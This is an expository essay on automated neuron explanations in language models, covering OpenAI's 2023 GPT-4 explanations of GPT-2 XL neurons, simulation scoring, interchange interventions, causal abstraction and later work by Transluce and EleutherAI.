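# Can automatically generated neuron explanations show how a language model computes its outputs?

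## Neurons, their explanations and the hope placed in them

An automatically generated neuron explanation is a short description, written by one language model, of the texts that activate a single small part of another. A typical one might read "names of months" or "words that introduce a comparison". OpenAI published the first large collection in 2023. Its researchers hoped that better descriptions of the parts would lead to an understanding of how the whole model computes its outputs. Whether such descriptions can do this depends on what the parts are and how the model combines them.

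### From text to next-token probabilities

A language model takes the beginning of a text and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. Tokens are the pieces that software splits a text into before the model processes it. Some are whole words and others, as *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) explains, are parts of words. During training, developers run the model on passages from a large corpus and adjust its weights, the numbers that determine its computations, to make the tokens that actually came next more probable. To generate text, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it and runs the model again.

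Nearly all large language models are transformers, a design from 2017. A transformer's computation is easiest to follow as a series of additions, a view that *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) worked out in detail. The model first looks up a vector for each token, called its embedding. In GPT-2 XL, the 1.5-billion-parameter model that OpenAI released in 2019, this vector has 1,600 entries. The vector then passes through a series of layers, 48 in GPT-2 XL, each containing an attention block and an MLP block. Each block computes something from the vector and adds the result to it. The running sum at each token position is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues describe it as a communication channel because it does no processing itself. Whatever an early layer adds remains available to all later layers, unless one of them cancels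 it out.

Attention blocks move information between positions. Each contains several attention heads that work in parallel. At a given position, a head computes a weight for that position and every earlier one, based on how well the vectors at the two positions match under learned matrices. It then adds a weighted mix of transformed vectors from those positions to the current position's residual stream. This can carry information about a noun to the position of a later pronoun.

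A transformer's neurons are in its MLP (multilayer perceptron) blocks, which many papers call feed-forward layers. These blocks work on each position separately. *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) points out that they hold about two-thirds of a transformer's parameters.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final vector by an unembedding matrix, which yields one number, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) explain in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* that because the residual stream is a sum and the unembedding is linear, each logit is also a sum, with one term for each attention head, one for each MLP block and one for the original embedding.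 Researchers can therefore calculate how much a component contributed directly to a token's logit. The model also rescales the vector at several points, and researchers usually treat the scale as fixed. A component's term doesn't include its indirect influence through later layers that take its output as part of their input.

### What a neuron is

An MLP block multiplies the residual-stream vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, usually four times as long, then applies a nonlinear function to each number in the list, then multiplies by another matrix to get back to the original length. A neuron is one entry in the longer list, taken after the nonlinear function. Its activation is the value of that entry at one token of one text. If *x* is the residual-stream vector, *w*_in the neuron's input weights, *w*_out its output weights and *g* the nonlinear function, then:

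activation = *g*(*x* · *w*_in)

contribution to the residual stream = activation × *w*_out

The block's output is the sum of these contributions over all its neurons, apart from a constant term that some models add.

For example, suppose a toy model has only three numbers in its residual stream, and *g* is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If *x* = (2, −1, 0.5) at some token and the neuron's input weights are (1, −0.5, 1), the product is 2 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 3, so the activation is 3. If the output weights are (0, 0.5, −1), the neuron adds (0, 1.5, −3) to the residual stream. Suppose this is the last layer and the unembedding weights for the token "while" are (1, 2, 0). The neuron then raises the logit of "while" by 1.5 × 2 = 3. If it leaves another token's logit unchanged, the odds of "while" against that token are multiplied by *e*³, or about 20. At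 a different token, where *x* = (−1, 1, 0.5), the product is −1 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1, so ReLU gives zero and the neuron adds nothing to the residual stream.

The input weights determine when the neuron is active, and the output weights determine what its activity adds. The formula does not require any relation between the two, so a person could know exactly which texts activate the neuron above without knowing that it promotes "while".

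Real models differ from the toy in some details. GPT-2 uses a smoother function than ReLU, and many newer models have another set of input weights that gates the activation. The main difference is size. GPT-2 XL has 4 × 1,600 = 6,400 neurons in each of its 48 layers, or 307,200 in all.

Ferrando and colleagues set out the usual argument that a single entry in a list of 6,400 might mean something. The model applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Without that function, one could rotate the whole list, so that each new entry was a mixture of the old ones, and undo the rotation in the next matrix. The model's outputs would stay the same, so there would be no more reason to expect a meaning in a single entry than in any mixture of entries. With the function, the rotation generally cannot be undone this way, which makes individual neurons more likely to stand for something by themselves.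 This is a reason to look at neurons first, but it does not guarantee that each has a single meaning. Many are polysemantic, meaning that they are active for several unrelated things.

Partly for that reason, researchers also work with units that they train for the purpose. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network trained to reconstruct a model's activations as a combination of a few units from a large learned dictionary. A transcoder is a similar sparse network trained to reproduce an MLP layer's output from its input. The learned units of both are called latents. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* describes transcoders with 49,152 latents per layer for GPT-2 Small, the smallest GPT-2 model, which has 3,072 neurons per layer. Latents have not replaced neurons, and at least one paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse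 Autoencoders* (2025), disputes how much they improve on them.

### Reading neurons by hand

The usual reason for looking inside a language model is that different computations can produce the same outputs. OpenAI gives the example of a model that relies on biased rules of thumb or engages in deception, whose answers might look just like those of a model that does neither. Elhage and colleagues add that developers and users keep discovering capabilities, some of them harmful, years after a model is trained. They compare the remedy to working backwards from a compiled program's machine instructions to something a person can read when the source code is missing. If this were possible for a language model, people might spot a problem before it appeared in an output.

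Neurons were a natural place to start because occasionally one was easy to interpret. Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained an older type of network to predict *War and Peace* and the source code of the Linux kernel one character at a time, then coloured the text according to the activation of single units. One unit started high on each new line and decayed with every character, in effect tracking the line's length. Another switched on inside quotation marks and stayed on for some 230 characters, although the training procedure could not directly pick up dependencies longer than 100. *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017) reported a single unit that tracked whether a review was favourable. A threshold on its activation classified film reviews with 92.30% accuracy, and using all 4,096 units raised this only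 to 92.88%. In an image model called CLIP, OpenAI found a neuron that responded to Spider-Man. These findings suggested that what a network does might be described in terms of its units. *Zoom In* (2020) went further for image models, arguing that studying the connections between neurons can reveal meaningful algorithms in the weights.

Researchers had noticed these units because they were striking. Geva and colleagues instead picked neurons at random, ten from each layer of a 16-layer transformer with 65,536 neurons. For each one, they retrieved the 25 sentence beginnings in the training data that activated it most. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that recurred in at least three of the 25, and found at least one for every neuron. A neuron in the first layer was active on text ending in "substitutes", and one in the last layer on text about television programmes.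 In general, the lower layers had more neurons for particular words and the upper layers more for topics. But the students found an average of 3.6 patterns per neuron, so a single short phrase would often have left something out. A typical input also activated hundreds of neurons in each layer. The researchers converted each neuron's output weights, and the layer's combined output, into a most likely next token. In at least 68% of cases the layer's token differed from that of every neuron, so even a perfect list of what each neuron favours would not have been enough to determine the layer's output.

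This kind of work is laborious. The students read 4,000 sentence beginnings to cover 160 neurons, about one in 400 of a model that was small even then. Covering all of GPT-2 XL in the same way would mean reading 7.7 million, and OpenAI considered manual inspection hard to apply to the models it had in mind, which had tens or hundreds of billions of parameters. Sampling is not an obvious solution if the aim is to catch a rare and dangerous behaviour, because the sample may not include the neurons involved. Researchers also could not simply skip the MLP layers and concentrate on attention. Elhage and colleagues studied small models without MLP layers in 2021 and called the omission a major weakness of their work. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) still describes these layers as difficult to interpret.

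### The hope of May 2023

On 9 May 2023 OpenAI published an attempt to hand the reading over to a machine. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave GPT-4, then the company's strongest model, texts together with a neuron's activations on them and had it write a short explanation, which they scored by how well GPT-4 could predict the neuron's activations from the explanation alone. They did this for all 307,200 neurons. (The announcement calls the model under study simply GPT-2; it was GPT-2 XL, as *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), a later test of the same explanations, specifies.)

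OpenAI wanted to do more than save labour. It presented the project as part of a plan to automate alignment research, the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Each new generation of models should write better explanations than the last, while human researchers would keep working at about the same pace. The team hoped that better explanations might make it possible to "rapidly uncover interesting qualitative understanding of model computations". In the longer term, they wanted models to form, test and revise hypotheses of any kind about another model, as a human researcher would. The eventual purpose was to examine the largest models for safety problems before and after release. They acknowledged that the technique was still a long way from detecting something like dishonesty.

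OpenAI reported that the vast majority of its first explanations scored poorly. A little over 1,000 neurons, roughly one in 300, had an explanation that scored at least 0.8, where 1 is perfect, and OpenAI says that most of these neurons were "not very interesting". My guess is that selection explains this, since a neuron that is active on one particular word is both easy to describe and dull. OpenAI also says that the team found many interesting neurons that GPT-4 did not understand. The list of contributions in the paper by Bills and colleagues credits individual researchers with some of the discoveries. Dan Mossing found neurons for similes by comparing neurons with simple single-token baselines, Steven Bills found one for breaks in a pattern, and Leo Gao found a "don't stop" neuron and was the first to notice that the explanations were too broad.

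One of the team's reservations about its own procedure was that it took a great deal of computing, which made it expensive. This problem has largely eased. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, later estimated that explaining 1.5 million SAE latents of GPT-2 would have cost about $200,000 with earlier methods, compared with $1,300 with its own pipeline using the open model Llama 3.1, or $8,500 using Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

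The remaining reservations are about this kind of explanation itself, so cheaper or more capable explainers would not necessarily resolve them. A neuron's behaviour may be too complicated for any short description. It may mix many concepts, or it may follow a single concept for which people have no word. In either case, even a better explainer could not capture the neuron's behaviour in a sentence.

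The explanations also leave out what happens after the neuron fires, because they describe its activity only as a function of the input text. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. Its activity might signal that the next word should begin with a capital letter, or it might add one to a running count of sentences. The explanation "active on full stops" would be true in both cases, even though the neuron's role in the model would be quite different.

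Finally, the explanations do not cover what makes the neuron fire. They describe a correlation between a kind of text and the neuron's activity, and OpenAI warns that even a high-scoring explanation could therefore do very badly on texts unlike those used to test it. Suppose a neuron is active on every date in a sample of news articles, and the explainer writes "dates". If the neuron's input weights actually pick out any four-digit number, the explanation will score well on the news articles but poorly on invoices, where many four-digit numbers are not dates.

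## What would count as understanding a computation

The label of a unit, such as a neuron, describes when the unit is active. OpenAI's explanations provide only labels. A unit's role is what its activity changes downstream. A mechanism is the way several roles together produce an output.

### Two neurons that fire on "not"

Suppose neurons A and B are both active on the word "not" and on nothing else. When A is active, an attention head carries its contribution to later positions, where it raises the logits of unfavourable words such as "disappointed" by 2. B's output weights are all close to zero, so it adds almost nothing to the residual stream even when it is active. The label "active on the word 'not'" fits both neurons perfectly, so any score that compares the label with their activations will be the same for both. But only removing A would change what the model writes.

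Suppose the model's input is "The film was not good. I was" and, without A, it would give "disappointed" and "delighted" equal probability. A makes "disappointed" *e*², or about 7.4, times as likely as "delighted". A's role is enough to explain this output. But A is just as active in "The film was not bad. I was", where "delighted" is more likely because a third neuron, C, is active on unfavourable words that follow "not" and lowers the logit of "disappointed" by 4. The net effect is −2, which makes "delighted" about 7.4 times as likely as "disappointed". A person who knew only A's role would wrongly predict "disappointed". The mechanism consists of A, C, C's larger effect on the logit, and the attention that carries both neurons' contributions forward.

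Something similar could easily happen in real models. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* suggests that a neuron in the first layer might detect a number while one in a middle layer compares two numbers, although "numerical values" would be a fair explanation of both. In probing, a related method, researchers train a small model to read information off a network's activations. Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, constructed a simple network in which a probe finds information that has no effect on the output, which shows that a network can encode information without using it.

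### From explanations to understanding in five premises

One way to reconstruct the argument behind OpenAI's hope is as five premises, which can fail separately.

1. Models can write explanations of units, and people or other models can check them. Correct predictions on new texts would support this, especially on texts that someone chose in order to break the explanation. It would be false if explanations did no better on such texts than explanations of randomly chosen other units, or if their wording were too vague to yield predictions. Vagueness is a real problem. More than 30% of OpenAI's explanations contain the phrase "related to", and *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* gives the example "mentions of pizza and related food items", which might cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both.

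2. The units suit short descriptions. The evidence for this would be units whose activity, including their weaker activity, one sentence covers almost completely. The evidence against it would be units that need a long list of unrelated items, or concepts spread over so many units that no single unit's share means much. Neurons could fail here and SAE latents could still pass.

3. One can tell from its description what a unit does in the model. To support this, researchers would have to change the unit's activation and see the output change as the description led them to expect. Neurons A and B are a counterexample, and if pairs like them were common, the premise would be false in general.

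4. The descriptions join into a mechanism. Here the test is whether an account that someone has assembled from separate roles correctly predicts what happens when several units change at once, and whether the behaviour survives the removal of everything the account omits. If predictions were right for single units but wrong for combinations, the premise would fail. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, makes the general point that analysing features describes activations in isolation, while many behaviours come from interactions across layers. Small errors also add up. If a behaviour depends on ten units and each description has an independent 90% chance of being right, the chance that all ten are right is only about 35%.

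5. A person can use the result to learn or predict something. Suppose people who have the account predict the model's behaviour on new inputs better than people who have only seen its outputs, or find a flaw that the others miss. That would be good evidence. If they did no better, or if some simpler method helped them just as much, the account would have added little, however accurate it was.

The last premise does not depend on all the others. For example, a researcher might learn from labels alone that a model distinguishes two kinds of sarcasm, without knowing how it uses the distinction. That would be a discovery about the model, but it would not explain any of its outputs.

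### Interchange interventions

Removing a unit can show that it matters, but usually leaves open what information it carries. An interchange intervention is a more specific test. Let *N* be a network and *L* a location in it, which can be one neuron or a group. The researcher picks two inputs, a base *b* and a source *s*, and then:

1. runs *N* on *s* and records the value at *L*, written *L*(*s*);
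2. runs *N* on *b*, but sets *L* to *L*(*s*) and lets the network compute everything after *L* as usual;
3. reads off the output, written *N*(*b*; *L* ← *L*(*s*)).

Geiger, Lu and colleagues illustrate this with a network that adds three digits, *x* + *y* + *z*. One hypothesis is that the network first computes *x* + *y* at some location and then adds *z*. The base input is (1, 2, 3), for which the network outputs 6, and the source input is (4, 5, 6). If the hypothesis is right, copying the value at that location from the source run into the base run should replace 1 + 2 with 4 + 5 and change the output to 9 + 3 = 12. The output would instead be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9 if the location held only *x*, 15 if it held the finished sum, and still 6 if the network did not use the location.

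To state the test in general, let *H* be the hypothesis, written as a small algorithm with a variable *V* that is supposed to correspond to *L*. One makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the results:

*N*(*b*; *L* ← *L*(*s*)) = *H*(*b*; *V* ← *V*(*s*))

Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps for which the two sides agree. The adding example has 1,000 possible inputs, which give a million pairs of base and source, and a computer can check them all. For a language model, researchers can check only a sample.

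The same method applies to neuron explanations. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes a test for a neuron with the explanation "years". The model reads "The year after 2023 is", but the neuron is set to the value it takes when the model reads "The year after 2000 is". If this neuron alone carries the year, the model should answer 2001. OpenAI's explanations mostly did poorly on tests of this kind. A neuron that supplies a tenth of the information about the year would probably fail, so failure counts much more against the claim that the neuron carries the concept by itself than against the claim that it contributes. The neuron might also carry years in some other task that nobody has tried. The paper therefore treats a single success as strong evidence for an explanation, and each failure as a reason for somewhat less confidence in it.

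### Causal abstraction

An algorithm is a causal abstraction of a network when its variables correspond to parts of the network in such a way that every intervention on one has the matching effect in the other. This gives a fairly exact meaning to the claim that a network "works by" some simple procedure. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) states the underlying idea that having a particular causal structure means satisfying counterfactual statements about what interventions would do.

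Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, break the step from network to algorithm into three operations: ignoring some of the neurons, treating groups of the remaining ones as single variables, and treating ranges of their activations as single values. In their main example, the input is four shapes, and the answer is True if the first two match and the last two match, or if neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks each pair and then checks whether the two results agree. The researchers built a small network by hand to follow this algorithm, with four neurons for each pair's result. Given triangle, triangle, triangle, square, the network answers False, because only the first pair matches. Replacing the activations of the first pair's four neurons with those from an input that begins with a square and a triangle changes the answer to True, because both results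 are now "no match". The network and the algorithm agree on every such swap, including more than half a million that take activations from two other inputs at once.

When a network learned the same task by training, researchers could not tell from the weights whether it followed the algorithm. But they could learn a rotation of its activations that made the algorithm fit. The algorithm's variables were in combinations of neurons rather than individual ones, so a label for each neuron could have missed them.

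Results on language tasks are less clear-cut. Geiger, Lu and colleagues trained two networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, using sentences with many words like "every" and "not". One network, based on an early transformer called BERT, got 88% right, and its internal structure partly matched an algorithm from formal logic. The other, an older type of network, got 46% right and showed no such match. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* explains that an accuracy of 100% on these swaps means the algorithm abstracts the network exactly, and anything lower means it does so approximately. For large language models, researchers can realistically aim only for an approximation. How accurate it needs to be depends on its use, because an approximation with an average accuracy of 95% could still fail in the dangerous cases.

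### The microprocessor

*Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (Jonas and Kording, 2017) gives a reason to doubt that we could reach such an account by describing every part carefully and then putting the descriptions together. Jonas and Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a system that people already understood completely, the MOS 6502 processor of the Apple I and the Commodore 64. They had its exact wiring diagram, with 3,510 transistors, and a simulation that could start up three video games. They could record or disable any transistor. They modeled the study on an essay by Yuri Lazebnik about whether a biologist could fix a radio. In the retelling in *The tale of the neuroscientists and the computer* (Brown, 2014), an engineer would trace the components and draw a circuit diagram, whereas a biologist would buy a hundred radios, cut a transistor out of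 each and see what happened.

Jonas and Kording first disabled transistors one at a time. In 1,565 cases this made no difference, and in 1,560 it prevented all three games from starting. Some transistors were necessary for only one game, but they belonged to general-purpose parts such as adders, so it would have been wrong to call one a "Donkey Kong transistor". Jonas and Kording then recorded how often each transistor switched on. The activity of a few depended strongly on the brightness of the last pixel on the screen, but none of the ones they presented had anything directly to do with that pixel's brightness. They also reduced the activity of all the transistors to six underlying components, one of which closely followed the signal that switches the processor between reading and writing memory. This finding was correct but did little to explain how the processor works.

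The brightness result is the closest parallel to neuron explanations. The label "most active at a certain brightness" would be accurate for such a transistor on these games and would score well, but it would be useless for working out the transistor's role. Disabling a transistor had a real effect, but the effect also suggested the wrong role, because whether a game starts is such a coarse measure. A good account of the processor hardly mentions transistors and instead describes how the chip fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, and has an arithmetic unit combine the contents of two registers. If language models are like this, an explanation of each neuron would be at the wrong level of detail even if it were true.

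Jonas and Kording's result may not carry over to language models. A language model is not a processor, and neither is a brain, as they admit. They also admit that they used their methods naively. Booting a game involves many functions at once, and they think that disabling transistors would have revealed more if the chip had been repeating a single arithmetic operation. Researchers who study language models can more or less arrange this by using prompts that differ only in a year or a name. They can also measure and manipulate a neural network perfectly, unlike the weather or a brain, as Geiger and colleagues point out in their 2023 paper. This control is not enough by itself, because Jonas and Kording had it over their simulated chip too. Their methods lacked a hypothesis about the chip's structure, and they write that with the right one, testing would be reasonably easy. Neuron explanations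 might help by suggesting variables that an algorithm could contain. Many of the explanations could be wrong and still serve this purpose, as long as someone tested the candidates.

### Many circuits for one behaviour

More than one explanation of a computation may pass the same tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks small enough that the researchers could list the possible explanations instead of searching for a good one. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each learned XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1 and 0 otherwise. A network could compute this by checking that at least one input is 1 and that the inputs are not both 1, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where the inputs differ.

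They first looked for circuits, meaning parts of the network that compute XOR perfectly on their own, and found 85. They then counted the ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates consistently with their activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit. Next they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where interchange interventions would confirm them. Both algorithms passed with 100% accuracy, and there were 159 ways to match them to the network. Most of these explanations are incompatible, in the sense that they describe the same behaviour at the same level of detail but involve different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different places.

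Widening the hidden layers from two neurons to five raised the median number of circuit interpretations from 38 to 910,000. None of the networks had exactly one interpretation, and preferring the simplest circuit did not narrow them to one either.

Part of this multiplicity comes from the circuit test, so it does not show that mechanisms are arbitrary. The test shows that some part of the network *can* do the job alone, but a network may contain several such parts, and the test does not establish how much the intact network relies on each. The interchange test is stricter in this respect, although it still left 159 candidates. Méloux and colleagues suggest even stricter criteria, under which an explanation must account for all of the network's states and justify whatever it leaves out. They also suggest requiring it to pass several different kinds of test. They found fewer explanations when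 they trained one network on up to four tasks in parallel, perhaps because it had less spare capacity. Language models learn far more tasks, so the problem might be milder for them, but nobody can list all the circuits of a language model to find out.

They also discuss a pragmatic reply, that an explanation may not need to be unique as long as it lets people predict and control the model. This seems right up to a point. If two accounts predict the same result for every intervention anyone might make, it makes no practical difference which one people choose. If they differ on some intervention, somebody can test them by carrying it out. The risk is that people will stop too early, when they have found one account that fits the experiments so far, and believe it must be the model's actual procedure.

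### What "qualitative" adds

OpenAI hoped for *qualitative* understanding, which is a less strict standard than a complete algorithm but still a definite one. In one sense, the weights and the arithmetic are already a perfect causal explanation of every output, as the 2023 paper by Geiger and colleagues notes, but that explanation is too long for anyone to learn from. A qualitative account is much shorter and leaves out the exact numbers, but it should still predict the direction in which an output will change. With the invented neurons, someone who knows what A and C do can predict that removing C will make "disappointed" more likely after "The film was not bad. I was", without knowing whether C's effect is −4 or −5. Guessing would give the right direction about half the time if increases and decreases were equally common, so an account has to do clearly better than that on texts and interventions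 that its author did not use to write it.

A short account also needs the right level of generality. Geiger and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Stephen Yablo, about a bird that has learned to peck at anything red. Saying that it pecked because the target was crimson would wrongly suggest that it would have ignored a scarlet one. "Active on the word 'not'" would be misleading in the same way if the neuron were also active on "never" and "hardly". An explanation can also be too broad, as "language about film reviews" would be for any of the three neurons.

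When effects oppose each other, a person can't predict the model's output without the numbers. Someone who knew only that A favours "disappointed" and that C works against it could not tell which word the model would choose after "not bad". They would also need to know that C's effect is larger.

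## How an explanation is written and scored

In 2023, Bills and colleagues at OpenAI used GPT-4 to explain neurons in GPT-2 XL, the subject model. GPT-4 was both the explainer, which wrote the explanations, and the simulator, which predicted activations from them. Bills and colleagues used these predictions to score the explanations.

### Explain, simulate and score

The procedure starts by running the subject model on a sample of its training data and recording each neuron's activation at every token. According to Lee, Oikarinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Prompt Tuning for Automated Neuron Explanations*, who reused OpenAI's code, the sample had 60,000 excerpts of 64 tokens each, or 3.8 million tokens. For each neuron, a program picks out the five excerpts with the highest activations. (Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, a summary for a class, give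 50,000 excerpts and the top 20.)

The explainer, GPT-4, receives these excerpts as a list of tokens, each with its activation next to it on a scale from 0 to 10. The prompt also includes a few solved examples to show what kind of answer is expected. GPT-4 replies with a short phrase, such as "names of months".

For scoring, the simulator receives the phrase and a text that the explainer did not see. At each token, it assigns a probability to every whole number from 0 to 10, and the predicted activation is the average of these numbers weighted by their probabilities. For example, if it gives 8 a probability of 60% and 3 a probability of 40%, the prediction is 6. OpenAI designed a prompt that produces the predictions for a whole text in one run of the simulator. This prompt works only with access to the simulator's probabilities, so Lee and colleagues could not use GPT-4 as their simulator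 and used a version of GPT-3.5 instead.

The simulation score is the Pearson correlation between the predictions and the real activations. If *s*ᵢ is the predicted activation at token *i*, *a*ᵢ the real one, and *s̄* and *ā* are their averages over all tokens, then:

*r* = Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)(*a*ᵢ − *ā*) / √[Σ(*s*ᵢ − *s̄*)² × Σ(*a*ᵢ − *ā*)²]

Suppose the explanation is "names of months" and the text has only six tokens:

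| | It | rained | in | May | and | June |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 |
| Predicted activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The real activations average 2 and the predictions average 3. Subtracting these averages gives (−2, −2, −2, 6, −2, 2) and (−3, −3, −3, 6, −3, 6). Multiplying the two lists token by token and adding the products gives 72. The sums of squares are 56 and 108, so the score is 72 / √(56 × 108), or about 0.93. The score is slightly below 1 because the simulator predicted that the neuron would be as active on "June" as on "May". With the explanation "words about the weather", it might have predicted 9 for "rained" and 0 for everything else, and the score would have been −0.29.

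The score depends only on the pattern of the predictions, so it would still be 0.93 if the simulator had predicted 3 for both months instead of 9. Squaring the score gives the share of the variation in a neuron's activations that the predictions account for, once they are rescaled to fit the activations as closely as possible. That share is 86% in the example, 64% for a score of 0.8, and about 2% for a score of 0.15.

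### Random texts and top-activating texts

The score also depends on which texts the simulator has to predict. One option is a random sample, which OpenAI called random-only scoring. Most neurons are rarely active, so a small random sample may contain no activations. The correlation is then undefined, because its formula divides by zero when all the real activations are zero. If the sample contains only one or two activations, the score depends almost entirely on whether the simulator predicts those correctly.

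OpenAI therefore also used top-and-random scoring. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* describes this as using ten texts, five with some of the neuron's highest activations and five chosen at random. The random texts are meant to penalise explanations that are too broad. Given the explanation "common English words", for example, the simulator would predict activity almost everywhere, and most of those predictions would be wrong.

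Top-and-random scoring is more lenient towards polysemantic neurons. Suppose a neuron is very active on months and moderately active on the names of hotels. All five of the top texts may be about months, so "names of months" would score well even though it leaves out hotel names. The team knew this but, as Atkinson and Feucht explain, thought it worth finding out whether the method would work if someone solved the problem of polysemantic neurons separately. OpenAI also released random samples from several ranges of each neuron's activations so that other researchers could score the explanations on a different mix.

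The team checked the correlation in two other ways. They replaced the real activations in GPT-2 XL with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed. This took too much compute to do routinely, but it suggested that the correlation was a reasonable proxy. They also had people compare explanations, because they worried that an explanation might score well if GPT-4 as explainer had found a wording that worked for GPT-4 as simulator but meant little to a person. People preferred the higher-scoring explanations.

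### The results of 2023

*Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an average score of 0.151 for OpenAI's explanations. Scores were lower in later layers, and Lee and colleagues note that the 1,000 best-explained neurons are mostly in the early layers. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* counts 1,700 neurons that scored at least 0.8. This is consistent with OpenAI's figure of "over 1,000", but is only 0.6% of the total.

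OpenAI compared the explanations with a much simpler baseline, a table that lists the neuron's average activation on each token in the vocabulary, regardless of context. The table predicts well for a neuron that is active on one word wherever the word occurs, but badly for one like the "don't stop" neuron, because "stop" gets the same prediction in "don't stop" as in "bus stop". An explanation that predicts no better than the table has captured nothing about context, although it may still be easier to read than a list of tokens.

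Human contractors wrote better explanations than GPT-4, but GPT-4 could improve its own by revising them. It proposed texts that might be counterexamples, received the neuron's real activations on them, and rewrote the explanation. For the explanation "names of months", it might propose "You may go now" and "April phoned her brother". If the neuron was active on the second but not the first, GPT-4 could add that the neuron also responds to months used as first names.

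Scores also depended on the size of each model. Larger explainers wrote better explanations, though Atkinson and Feucht describe the improvement as slow. Larger simulators predicted better but did not reach human performance. Larger subject models had much lower scores, and OpenAI suggests that their later layers may be harder to explain. These results are hard to interpret because a low score can mean that the explanation is bad, that the simulator misapplied it, or that no short phrase fits the neuron. OpenAI raised scores by training subject models with a different activation function, which is some evidence for the third possibility because it changes the neurons themselves.

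Lee and colleagues tested whether the format of the explainer's prompt caused the low scores. A person would struggle to read a text with a number after every word, so they showed GPT-4 the plain text followed by a list of its most activating tokens. This reduced the average prompt from 2,338 tokens to 959. With the weaker GPT-3.5 as explainer, the average score on random neurons rose from 0.096 to 0.125. With GPT-4 it rose only from 0.121 to 0.124, so the original prompt format does not explain GPT-4's low scores.

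Five of the researchers also rated the explanations from 1 to 5, without knowing which prompt had produced each one. They used neurons that had scored above 0.35 in OpenAI's data. GPT-4's explanations averaged about 4.4, but the simulation score averaged only 0.23 on neurons selected in the same way. The gap may be partly because the raters judged each explanation against a display of the neuron's activations, where a phrase that fits the visible peaks looks right. A simulator, however, has to predict a number for every token, including those where the neuron's activation is unexpectedly low.

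### Smaller models trained for the job

By October 2024, Choi and colleagues at the research group Transluce had described every neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta with 458,752 neurons in 32 layers. They kept OpenAI's basic procedure but trained small models to carry it out.

Their explainer sees between 10 and 20 top-activating texts, with braces around the most activating tokens instead of a number after each token. It writes many candidate explanations for a neuron, and the simulator scores them all to find the best. The scores can differ widely. For one neuron in the last layer, an explanation about "official documentation" scored 0.01 and one about stability and reliability scored 0.08. A third listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", and scored 0.86. The activating texts included capital letters from a financial notice and text in Russian and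 Italian, so a single attempt could easily miss the pattern.

Scoring dozens of candidates for every neuron with a large simulator would have taken too much compute. Choi and colleagues instead trained the 8-billion-parameter Llama model to predict the activations directly, without the long instructions and examples. They then had OpenAI's small GPT-4o-mini write 50 candidates for each of 2,000 neurons and trained it further on the highest-scoring ones. With 50 attempts per neuron, the trained version did as well as the original would have done with 150. More attempts kept improving the results, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

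Neurons in this Llama model can activate positively or negatively, so each one needs two explanations. The two are sometimes related. For example, one neuron had strongly positive activations on texts that mention the "east coast" and the "eastern sierra", and strongly negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest.

The project cost about $21,000, or 4.6 cents per neuron, and three-quarters of that was spent on writing the candidates. To judge the quality of the explanations, Choi and colleagues had a human expert, one of the researchers, describe 100 random neurons using the same texts. The expert could check each description with the simulator and revise it. On texts that neither the expert nor the automatic method had used to choose an explanation, the automatic explanations scored 0.61 on average and the expert's scored 0.55. The automatic explanation scored higher for 75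 of the 100 neurons.

The comparison was uneven, so it may not reverse OpenAI's finding that people do better. The program had 25 attempts per neuron, while the expert made about three, and the simulator had been trained on explanations in the program's style. When Choi and colleagues repeated the comparison with an ordinary 70-billion-parameter Llama model as simulator, the automatic explanations averaged 0.38 and the expert's 0.34, a smaller lead than before. Both averages fell by more than a third, although the explanations and neurons were the same. The difference between 0.151 and 0.61 therefore doesn't show that explanations had become four times as good.

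The scores also followed a different pattern across layers, declining from the first to the eleventh and then rising again. The steady decline in GPT-2 XL is therefore not a general rule about deep layers.

### Detection and fuzzing

*Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) makes scoring cheaper in another way, by giving the scoring model the easier task of predicting whether a unit is active rather than its exact activation. The paper focuses mainly on SAE latents, which are zero at almost every token, so whether a latent is active is most of what there is to predict.

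In detection, a language model receives the explanation and five texts, and answers yes or no to whether each text fits it. One solved example in the prompt has an explanation about the "tight end" position in American football. The right answer is yes for a text about the player Rob Gronkowski and no for one about the months in *The Lord of the Rings*.

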